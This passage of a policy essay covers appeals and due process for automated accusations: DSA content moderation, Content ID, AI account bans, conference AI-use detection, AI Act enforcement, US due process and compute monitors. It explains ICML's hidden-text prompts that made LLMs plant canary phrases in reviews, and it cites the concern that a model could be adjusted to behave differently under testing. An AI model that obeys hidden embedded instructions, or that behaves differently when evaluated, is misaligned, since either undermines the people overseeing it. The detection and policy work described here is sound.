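An AI developer might copy a forbidden model to another site within hours of a warning. That risk could justify an immediate shutdown with a hearing soon afterwards, as with a frozen bank account. It would be a poor reason to withhold notice of a ban on future contracts, because the developer could not avoid that ban by copying the model.

Governments keep evidence secret because it can expose an informant or a method of surveillance. They may also stop sharing information if they expect it to become public, which is one reason Malanjum suggests publishing only redacted reports. Under the Hesai ruling, the Pentagon can still withhold classified material. When the case against a company is mostly secret, the company has little it can respond to, so some countries let security-cleared advocates see the material on its behalf.

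But some of what governments withhold isn't sensitive. The Pentagon took the 5.32% figure from two web posts. It could have shown them to WuXi without putting any source at risk.

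## Do appeals correct automated content moderation?

Appeals reverse a large share of the moderation decisions that users contest, but users contest very few. Content moderation, in which an online platform decides which posts, products and accounts to remove or restrict, happens on a far larger scale than sanctions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion notices of such decisions in about six months of 2026, and software alone made 43% of the decisions.

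### The European system

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to identify the rule, the facts and any use of automated tools, and explain how to appeal.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the user broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Software can therefore make the first decision alone, but it can't decide the complaint alone. It may still handle most of the review,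 because staff must supervise the process but don't have to study every case.

A user can also take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, and the platforms pay most of the cost. A platform must deal with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Users keep the right to go to court.

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms, not the law, so the appeals process the DSA requires mostly covers rules that companies wrote. A legislature could also require an appeals process for decisions enforcing AI companies'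 bans on distillation.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The reversal rate was 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

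The DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Platforms did this about 1.65 million times in those six months, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million. The platform whose decision is being challenged also decides who has complained too much, although some of those users were surely abusing the system.

### When the reviewer cannot see the evidence

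Very few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the outside cases that ended in a decision, but much of that figure probably reflects missing evidence rather than bad moderation.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this happens. The centre, one of the certified bodies, covers six social media platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it can decide for the user by default. From April 2025 to March 2026 it made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of its total. Platforms lost 88% of all cases, including defaults, and 59% of the 2,907 cases where the centre saw the content.

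Even the 59% mixes two kinds of dispute. Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. Users whom a platform had accused of breaking a rule won less often:

| Dispute | Cases decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
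| Platform left up content that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Suspensions are the most serious penalty and the hardest to review. More than 5,000 suspended users brought eligible cases to the centre, but in most of them the platform did not supply the post that triggered the suspension. Sometimes the platform said it could not find the post, or sent only the user's profile text. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases.

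The process can work when a platform cooperates. A Romanian user contested a TikTok suspension for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok supplied the post in May, and the centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike against the account.

A favourable decision has little value if the platform ignores it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's conclusion in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of complainants against Meta got what they asked for.

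User Rights also gives the platform the user's explanation at the start of a case and invites it to reconsider. This settled 35.8% of its completed cases without a ruling, but only about 2% at one platform.

### Content ID

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, leaves the first review to the accuser. Rightsholders such as record companies supply reference copies of their work, and software makes a claim when an uploaded video matches one. The rightsholder can then block the video or, as happens with over 90% of claims, take its advertising income.

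One bad reference copy can produce thousands of false claims. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* describes a news channel that supplied NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference copy. YouTube's system then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own.

When an uploader disputes a copyright claim on YouTube, the claim lapses if the claimant does not reply within 30 days. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop it or file a legal request to remove the video. A removal can put a copyright strike on the uploader's account. The uploader can still send a formal counter-notice. The claimant then normally has ten working days to go to court, and if they do not, YouTube restores the video.

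YouTube's Content ID system made 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. They also won 75% of the appeals they made after losing a dispute.

Neither figure measures the software's accuracy. A claimant who never replied may have had a valid claim that was not worth defending. Uploaders with a good case may have given up because an appeal takes time and risks a strike. In the second half of 2023, uploaders appealed 6% of the disputes they lost, although more than half of all appeals in that period succeeded.

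Low dispute rates also don't prove that software makes fewer mistakes than people. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims that year and 0.54% of automated ones. Staff may have made more errors, but they may also have handled the videos where copyright was hardest to judge.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

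Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". It can differ greatly from the actual error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those a platform has penalised.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. Of the 100 users whose posts broke no rule, 30 appeal (30%). Of the other 900, 18 appeal (2%). An appeal body that makes no mistakes reverses 30 of these 48 removals, or 62.5%. This reversal rate is more than six times the error rate, but the 70 wrong removals that were not appealed still stand.

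The first row below is this example, and the others change who appeals or how many removals are wrong:

| Wrong removals out of 1,000 | Good appeals | Bad appeals | Reversal rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 62.5% | 70 |
| 100 | 30 | 90 | 25% | 70 |
| 300 | 30 | 18 | 62.5% | 270 |

In the second row, more rule-breakers appeal, so the reversal rate falls even though the platform is no more accurate. In the third, the platform makes three times as many mistakes, but only 10% of the people affected by them appeal, and the reversal rate stays the same. The reversal rates of 93.5% at SHEIN and 9.6% at YouTube therefore don't show which company makes more mistakes.

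Estimating an error rate requires re-examining a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed. Michigan's review of its fraud findings came closer to this than any appeal statistic does, because it covered people who had not appealed.

### Researchers who lose their accounts

AI companies use automated detection on their customers, who include AI researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Account holders filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, about 11%. Anthropic does not report how many of the bans were fully automated.

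If each of those 42,000 reversals corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be anywhere in that range, or above it if Anthropic also rejected valid appeals. Many banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who never intended to appeal.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The campaign website No AI Lockout, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that 1,700 of 52,000 appeals (3.3%) succeeded in that period. The success rate then tripled while bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

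A banned user appeals by logging in and filling out a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Users of its consumer plans can still export their data after a ban for breaking the usage policy, so a researcher can keep a copy of the disputed conversations to use in a defence. However, the reviewers work for Anthropic. The European system already covers part of the company's business, since Anthropic publishes DSA reports for certain features of Claude.ai, but Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about Claude.

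Security and biology researchers are especially at risk of being falsely flagged. Someone testing a hospital's defences may ask a model for the same code as someone planning to attack the hospital, so a classifier given only the request cannot distinguish them. One remedy is verified access, in which the company checks a researcher's identity and purpose in advance, then relaxes some of its restrictions. This addresses part of the attribution problem before anyone is accused, but the check itself may be wrong. An independent researcher without a university or employer to vouch for them could fail it, and would then need a way to contest the refusal.

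### Conferences that police AI use

AI researchers also face automated accusations from their own conferences, and a rejected paper can delay a career. In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to them had used AI to write reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught the reviewers.

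ICML had two rules for reviewers. One banned large language models (LLMs), and the other allowed reviewers to use them for limited help. Nobody who strongly preferred the second rule had to work under the first. In each paper's PDF, the organisers hid text that a person would not see but that instructed an LLM to include two phrases in its review. They had drawn the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion.

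The organisers found 795 offending reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own papers, which ICML rejected. The organisers first gave this figure as all 506 and corrected it eight days later.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar and colleagues, tests a method that uses hidden text to detect such reviews. The paper puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001 and reports no false positives in more than ten thousand reviews. But the method can miss violations, because a reviewer who knew about the hidden text could remove it, and some models ignored it.

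The evidence was strong, but the procedure was weaker. Agarwal and colleagues do not mention asking reviewers for an explanation before rejecting their papers. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, had helped invent the detection method he was partly responsible for using. The penalty also fell on co-authors who had broken no rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of an offender's papers and give the offender's name to other conferences or journals that ask, but it sets out no way to appeal.

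Some scientists objected to the hidden prompts, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Shah told the magazine that researchers had shown "overwhelming support".

NeurIPS (2026), another leading AI conference, relied on much less certain evidence in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers ran a commercial detector, Pangram, which classifies passages as AI-generated based on their text. Each paper's score was the share of its passages that Pangram flagged.

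As a precaution, the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more. They also switched to shorter passages, which cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. They tested permitted uses of AI on only ten text samples, none of which Pangram flagged. That result is compatible with an error rate as high as 26% per passage, though a paper would need many such errors to reach a high score.

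The organisers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, normally with no appeal. For another 123 papers, authors could submit a version history to show that they had developed the substance themselves and checked the AI's edits. The organisers thought the research community should not bear the burden of finer distinctions, so they required authors to provide the proof.

The right to appeal did not always depend on the strength of the evidence. An author whose paper scored between 80% and 90% could usually appeal, but the organisers rejected 22 papers without appeal, at scores as low as 50%, because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared any use. An author who truthfully denied using AI could therefore lose the chance to prove it. The organisers also used a lower threshold if an author had another rejected paper, so one false positive could make a second more likely.

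### From millions of posts to a few serious cases

An agreement limiting AI development might produce millions of flags a year but only a few findings serious enough for a shutdown or sanctions. Random audits and error rates would be useful for the flags, as they would be for posts, but would show little about the serious findings. If an appeal body overturned three of the first ten, the long-run overturn rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. With so few cases, the agreement could require a full independent review of every serious finding, whether or not the accused appealed. That would also protect people who don't know how to appeal or can't afford to.

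Delay also matters more here than in content moderation. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which may be tolerable for a deleted photograph. The cloud company from the earlier example would lose the use of 2,000 chips for that long, and restoring them would not bring back its customers.

The early chance to explain is worthwhile even when there are few cases. The cloud company could show on the first day that its engineers had run a bulk test, and the verifier could withdraw the finding before either side had spent much on it. ICML's use of random phrases might also carry over. A company that suspects distillation could plant random markers in its model's answers and calculate the odds of a coincidence. The markers would show where a rival's training data came from, but not how the rival had obtained it.

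Content ID's deadline is harder to apply to a shutdown. The cloud company could restart its chips unless the verifier produced its evidence in time, so a government with a secret source might have to choose between exposing the source and letting a real violator restart. But without a deadline, the company could be left waiting, like the suspended Facebook users, for a review of evidence that the reviewer never receives.

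## What rights does an accused developer or researcher have today?

A company that the European Commission accuses of breaking the AI Act can see much of the evidence, reply in writing and challenge a fine in court. An American company's rights depend on the constitutional guarantee of due process and on the law it is accused of breaking. Researchers have strong protection in a criminal trial but much less if the penalty is losing their work. In an emergency, both the EU and the United States let officials impose a restriction first and hear the accused later.

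### A case under the EU's AI Act

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. According to Freshfields, another law firm, a panel of independent scientists can alert the office if they suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. These alerts are the closest thing to a flag in this system, and they carry no penalty.

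The procedure for imposing a fine is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). These are its main rules:

| Stage | What the regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Opening a case (Article 5) | The Commission may open a case over conduct that could lead to a fine. It can demand documents and test the model beforehand. |
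| Closing a case (Article 6) | If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case formally. It can reopen it, for example if the company gave misleading information. |
| Written reply (Article 7) | The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus supporting evidence. |
| Access to the file (Article 8) | Access begins only after the preliminary findings. The company gets the documents they mention, minus secrets. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see more. |
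| Confidentiality (Article 9) | Whoever supplied a document can claim that it contains secrets. The Commission can overrule the claim, but must first allow a week for objections. |
| Time limits (Articles 10 and 11) | The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the clock, up to ten years plus any time in court. It then has five years to collect. |

The preliminary findings give a company a formal accusation it can answer before the penalty, which Moonshot and DeepSeek never had. The regulation provides only for a written answer, whereas a company accused under EU competition law can ask for an oral hearing. The draft allowed as little as 14 days to reply, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe, the technology industry's trade association, asked for at least four weeks,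 and up to two months for complex cases, in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The final minimum is 21 days. A company can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The Commission investigates the company, writes the findings and decides on the fine, so a court is the first independent body to rule on the case. The Commission may also hire outside experts to test a model. CCIA Europe complained that the draft rules gave companies no formal way to object to an expert, and the final version lets them submit objections. But an objection about an expert's qualifications or independence is a ground for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unqualified or not independent.

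The Commission can also make a company switch off any logs that would record the testing. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Uuk argues that a company watching the tests could adjust its model's behaviour to pass them. CCIA Europe replies that companies need the logs for security. Switching them off also makes it harder for a company to defend itself, because it must rely on the Commission's record of what the testers asked and how the model answered.

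Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. On appeal, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. A company normally has two months to sue, and must obey the decision in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

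### Could a provider see how an automated tool works?

Suppose the Commission's software estimates that a company used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. That is above the 10^25 threshold for notifying the Commission, and the company never did so. The estimate is based on the chips running at 60% of their peak speed, but they ran at 40%. The true total was 0.8 × 10^25, so the company did not have to notify anyone. To prove this, the company needs to see the assumed chip speed as well as the estimate.

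The regulation does not mention automated tools. If the preliminary findings cited the software's report, the company would receive a copy with the secrets removed. Its outside experts could also see technical documents from the software's supplier, if those were in the Commission's file. But companies have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission might argue that its own code and test results are internal. The outside experts cannot share secret material with the company's engineers, who would be most likely to notice that the 60% figure was wrong.

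The best precedent favours the accused company. In 2013 the European Commission blocked the delivery firm UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on an economic model of how prices would change. It had altered the model during the case without showing UPS the final version. In 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that this violated UPS's right to defend itself. UPS only had to show that it might have defended itself better, not that it would have won. An AI company could make the same argument about software that estimates FLOP, though no court has yet considered it.

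UPS at least knew that the Commission was using a model. For government decisions about individuals, Landau and colleagues recommend telling people when an automated process has wholly or partly decided their case. They also want the system to be able to reproduce any decision that someone challenges. The EU regulation sets neither requirement for the Commission's software.

### Why people have rights that companies lack

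Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A parallel law applies to EU institutions. Article 22 may still apply when an official signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a researcher might challenge a monitor's risk score even if an official had approved the penalty.

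In 2025 the court ruled that people can ask how an automated process used their data to reach a result. If the operator claims the answer is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the operator's interests against the person's. This would help a researcher whom software had flagged based on keystrokes and experiment logs, but not the cloud company from the earlier example, because the power trace of 2,000 chips is not personal data.

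The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in *Article 86*. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask what part an AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only AI systems on a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and managing workers, and only where no other EU law already provides it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that these restrictions will limit the right's practical effect.

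A researcher could use Article 86 of the EU AI Act if an employer fired them after an AI system searched their logs for forbidden experiments. A power monitor at a data centre does not clearly fit any category on the Act's list of high-risk systems. The main duties for listed systems will not apply until December 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. Even then, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but no power to overturn the decision.

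### How an American court might weigh a halted training run

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's or company's property without due process. This rule does not restrict private companies, so a researcher could not use it to challenge Anthropic for closing an account.

Courts usually decide how much process the government owes by applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court said judges should weigh three things:

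- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. The court thought that written medical evidence was fairly reliable, and he could still get a full hearing and back payments later.

If Congress let an agency halt illegal training, and a monitor flagged a run on 20,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, a halt would cost the company $1.2 million a day. The company could normally restart from a saved copy of the model, so it would lose time and money but not the work already done.

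The risk of a mistake depends on the monitor. In the earlier example, only 9% of flags were correct. If the agency halted 100 runs on flags like these, 91 would be legal, and each day of the halt would cost their owners about $109 million in total. If the agency first waited a day to hear from the companies, the nine illegal runs would continue for another day. Counting only these costs, waiting is better unless an extra day of one illegal run does more than about $12 million of harm.

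The result would reverse if two independent monitors had both flagged the run. About 99 of 100 such runs would be illegal, so an immediate halt would be justified if an extra day of illegal training did more than about $12,000 of harm. Judges do not apply the test this mechanically, and nobody knows how much harm an extra day of training a dangerous model would do. But a company would need the monitor's error rate to argue for a hearing, and only the government might have it.

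### State laws and private auditors

California's SB 53 gives accused companies more protection, because the state must sue before it can collect a penalty. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a court can impose up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

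In either state, an automated finding would only be evidence in a lawsuit. The attorney general would normally have to show that a violation was more likely than not. The company could demand the monitor's test results and question the state's experts under oath, though a judge might restrict who could see trade secrets. A lawsuit is probably the best existing chance to examine an automated tool, but it can take years.

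The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January. Neither deadline concerns a procedure for disputing an auditor's finding. Unless the standards include one, a company would have to rely on its contract with the auditor.

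Existing agreements with evaluators focus on secrecy. Anthropic said in October that it could require narrow redactions in reports by METR, an independent evaluator, but could not veto the reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports of its four embedded evaluators and ask them to delay publication. Redacting a trade secret does not correct a mistaken conclusion, and it can harm others, for example by removing the log entry that would clear an employee whom the report criticises.

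### What would protect a researcher

The MIRI draft leaves penalties for forbidden research to each country, and its Article IX does not mention a hearing, an appeal or a standard of proof. Only states can use the dispute procedure in Article XI, so a researcher would need a government to take up the case.

An American facing prison would have a right to a jury trial and to proof beyond reasonable doubt. They could also argue that the law was too vague. The draft restricts training methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for advanced AI, and a court might decide that an ordinary researcher could not tell how large a reduction counts as dramatic. Someone facing a lesser penalty, such as losing a research permit, would have weaker rights, and under *Mathews* might be entitled only to a letter and a chance to reply.

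Scher and colleagues include one useful protection, which is that researchers could ask the coalition's Research Controls division whether planned work was legal. A written answer would be strong evidence of good faith, though the division could later change which work is legal. The American ban on retroactive criminal laws should protect work finished before the change.

Other parts of the draft could expose researchers to more suspicion. Officials from the United States and China could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, and the coalition could track their employment. The researcher's home country may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct, but the article provides no right to a lawyer or to silence.

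The draft also cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop whistleblowers from reporting violations. It does not clearly do the same for an accused researcher who wants to release an employer's logs to prove that no violation occurred.

### When can a penalty come before the hearing?

American courts have long let officials act first if waiting would be dangerous. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten. The owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong. In 1981 the court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop dangerous mining. A mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

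*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is closer to a case about an automated finding because officials relied on a technical test. A laboratory found a drug in a racehorse, and New York officials suspended its trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days under rules that presumed the trainer was responsible. The Supreme Court allowed officials to suspend a trainer before a full hearing because the test gave them reasonable grounds. But it ruled for Barchi because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided the case.

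By that reasoning, an agency might lawfully shut down the cloud company's 2,000 chips overnight if the monitor were reliable and a hearing followed within days. But a monitor whose flags are correct 9% of the time would be much harder to defend than a laboratory test.

Anthropic has already fought a US government restriction imposed before it had a full chance to respond, though no automated monitor was involved. In February 2026 the Pentagon used two separate laws to label the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its objections to some military uses of its Claude models. In March a federal judge in California suspended one of the designations, partly because Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond. In August she ruled that that designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*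 (Kelley, 2026).

The law behind the other designation normally gives a company 30 days to respond, but lets officials act first if national security is at urgent risk. The Pentagon dated both its notice to Anthropic and its final determination 3 March. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit upheld this designation in September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". A company can't disprove a fear about its future conduct with records of what it has done.

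The EU's emergency power is also broad. Before opening a case, the Commission can order interim measures if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. It can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the company has answered. The regulation sets no time limit on these measures, and the company has no right to see the file until the Commission issues its preliminary findings.

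CCIA Europe argues that the Commission's power to order interim measures is unlawful. In its view, the AI Act allows them only against AI systems, not the underlying models, and the Commission cannot give itself new powers through an implementing regulation. Uuk argues that failures in a widely used model can spread quickly, and wanted the power to continue after a case opens. The final regulation kept the power but limited it to the period before a case opens.

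CCIA Europe also objected that the draft gave companies no hearing on interim measures, and the final Article 5 does not mention one. But the AI Act may fill the gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the Act's provision giving model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), an EU law on product checks. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for an order and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order. A company could argue that these rights also apply to interim measures.

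As a milder option, the European Commission can use *Article 93* to ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale or recall it. It may hold a "structured dialogue" first, and the provider can then offer commitments that end the matter without a fine. Nobody has to switch anything off before the discussion, but a provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

### Chips that switch themselves off

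Automatic shut-off would impose a penalty immediately after a finding, without anyone having to decide that the particular company deserved it. In one proposed design, a chip runs only while it has a valid digital licence, which a regulator must renew. Another design would let a monitor disable the chip directly.

The false-alarm rates measured so far are much too high to let each alarm disable a chip. Monitors like Kimpson's could raise 5,000 or more false alarms a day at the cloud company. If each one disabled a chip, any job that needed all the chips to work in step would keep stopping.

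Under the MIRI draft, an operator could also have to shut down its chips without being accused of anything. Scher and colleagues expect that current monitoring technology has security flaws. Until it matures, they think chips would probably have to be either continuously inspected on site or kept off. An operator could therefore lose the use of its chips because the verifier's equipment was inadequate. It would have no accusation to rebut, and proving its honesty might not get the chips turned back on.

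Expiring licences could leave time for a hearing if the regulator had to announce ten days ahead that it would not renew a licence, because the operator could respond while its chips were still running. But a violator could also keep running its chips for those ten days. At the per-chip speed Scher and colleagues assume for a set of 16 H100s, 2,000 H100s would reach the draft's upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. The regulator would have to give less notice or restrict the chips during the notice period.

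Restrictions may be the better choice. The draft allows the technical body to limit how fast chips exchange data. Training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections can prevent large-scale training while leaving the chips able to serve customers. The cloud company had declared its chips for that use, so it could keep most of its business during the inquiry, while an illegal training run would have to stop. This might not work for an honest company whose permitted work needs fast connections.

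### Who pays for a wrongful halt?

An innocent company would probably have to bear most of its losses. American law makes it hard to recover money for mistakes that officials make while exercising lawful discretion. The constitutional right to compensation for property taken for public use often does not help either. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled that the government owed nothing to an innocent wholesaler whose medicines prosecutors had seized as evidence against somebody else and kept until they expired.

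EU institutions must pay for damage caused by a sufficiently serious breach of the law, but the company has to prove that the breach caused its loss. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion after the Commission blocked its purchase of TNT using an economic model that it had wrongly withheld from UPS. By the time a court annulled that decision, FedEx had bought TNT. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the claim for damages because UPS had not shown that the Commission's error had cost it the deal. An AI developer that lost three months to a wrongful ban might find it just as hard to prove that it would otherwise have released its model first.

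The MIRI draft's articles on chip monitoring, research penalties and disputes do not provide for compensation. A future agreement could require it whether or not the verifier was at fault. A verifier that had to pay $1.2 million for each day of a wrongful halt would have a strong reason to check its evidence quickly, but it might also hesitate to stop a real violation. Paying from a fund that all member states supported would reduce that hesitation but also weaken the incentive to avoid mistakes.

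Private accusers could pay a deposit. A company that asks a US federal court for a preliminary order against a rival must normally put up money to cover the rival's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt.

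## How could the accused inspect the evidence when both sides have secrets?

The accused could have the evidence checked by someone both sides trust with it, such as a security-cleared lawyer or an independent laboratory, or by a sealed computer that discloses only what both sides agreed it could. Courts and sports bodies have long used trusted people and laboratories in this way. Engineers have demonstrated parts of the sealed computer system, but nobody appears to have used one to settle a dispute over AI development.

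An accuser who explains exactly how a monitor works teaches violators how to avoid it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that the tests themselves may also be dangerous, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons in a model may have to contain some of that knowledge. The accused has as much to protect. To prove that its engineers were running a bulk test, the cloud company from the earlier example might have to reveal a customer's data and model weights to a verifier that works partly for a rival state.

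### Summaries and special advocates

The simplest compromise is to give the accused a summary that leaves out the secrets. In American criminal trials, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary, but only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. "Our systems detected activity consistent with training" would fail that test, because the cloud company could only deny it. "The power draw of hall B rose and fell once a second from 1 to 4 a.m. on 3 June" would probably pass, because an engineer could look up what was running then. This summary would reveal that the verifier has a power meter, but not the threshold its software uses.

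If even a summary would reveal too much, some countries appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused in a closed hearing. Britain used special advocates after 2001 for foreigners it detained without trial as suspected terrorists. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to give them useful instructions. The court found that four detainees knew too little. For two of them, the government had disclosed evidence about money they had allegedly raised, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism.

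Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with the accused. An advocate for the cloud company might read about a suspicious one-second rhythm without knowing that bulk tests can produce it, and be unable to ask the company's engineers, who do know. British special advocates have also complained that they had little practical ability to call expert witnesses. A dispute over a monitor would need an engineer cleared to see the evidence, as well as a cleared lawyer. The outside experts who can see secret files in an EU case face the same barrier to consulting the company's staff.

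### Reviewing the monitor's code

Independent experts can also read the monitor's source code, the program text its programmers wrote. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, the machine police used to measure breath alcohol. Its manufacturer, Draeger, eventually let two outside firms examine the code, one for each side.

The defendants' firm listed thousands of possible faults. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided that most did not affect the readings and that the machine was generally reliable, but it ordered one error corrected. If a driver's first two breaths gave results too far apart, police took a third, and the program could then report a wrong final figure. In its wider inquiry, the court found that many women over 60 could not supply as much breath as the machine required, which put them at risk of being charged with refusing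 the test, so it lowered the minimum for them. The court also told the state to build a database of test results for defendants to use.

By 2013 the state had still not installed the revised software, and the court let it keep using the machines. In 2018 the court excluded more than 20,000 breath tests after the state charged a police sergeant with falsely certifying a temperature check during calibration. Nobody could have discovered a false certification by reading the code. An accused AI company would similarly need a power monitor's calibration records as well as its software. Code review is also less useful for monitors that learn from data, because their behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training.

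### Testing the sample again

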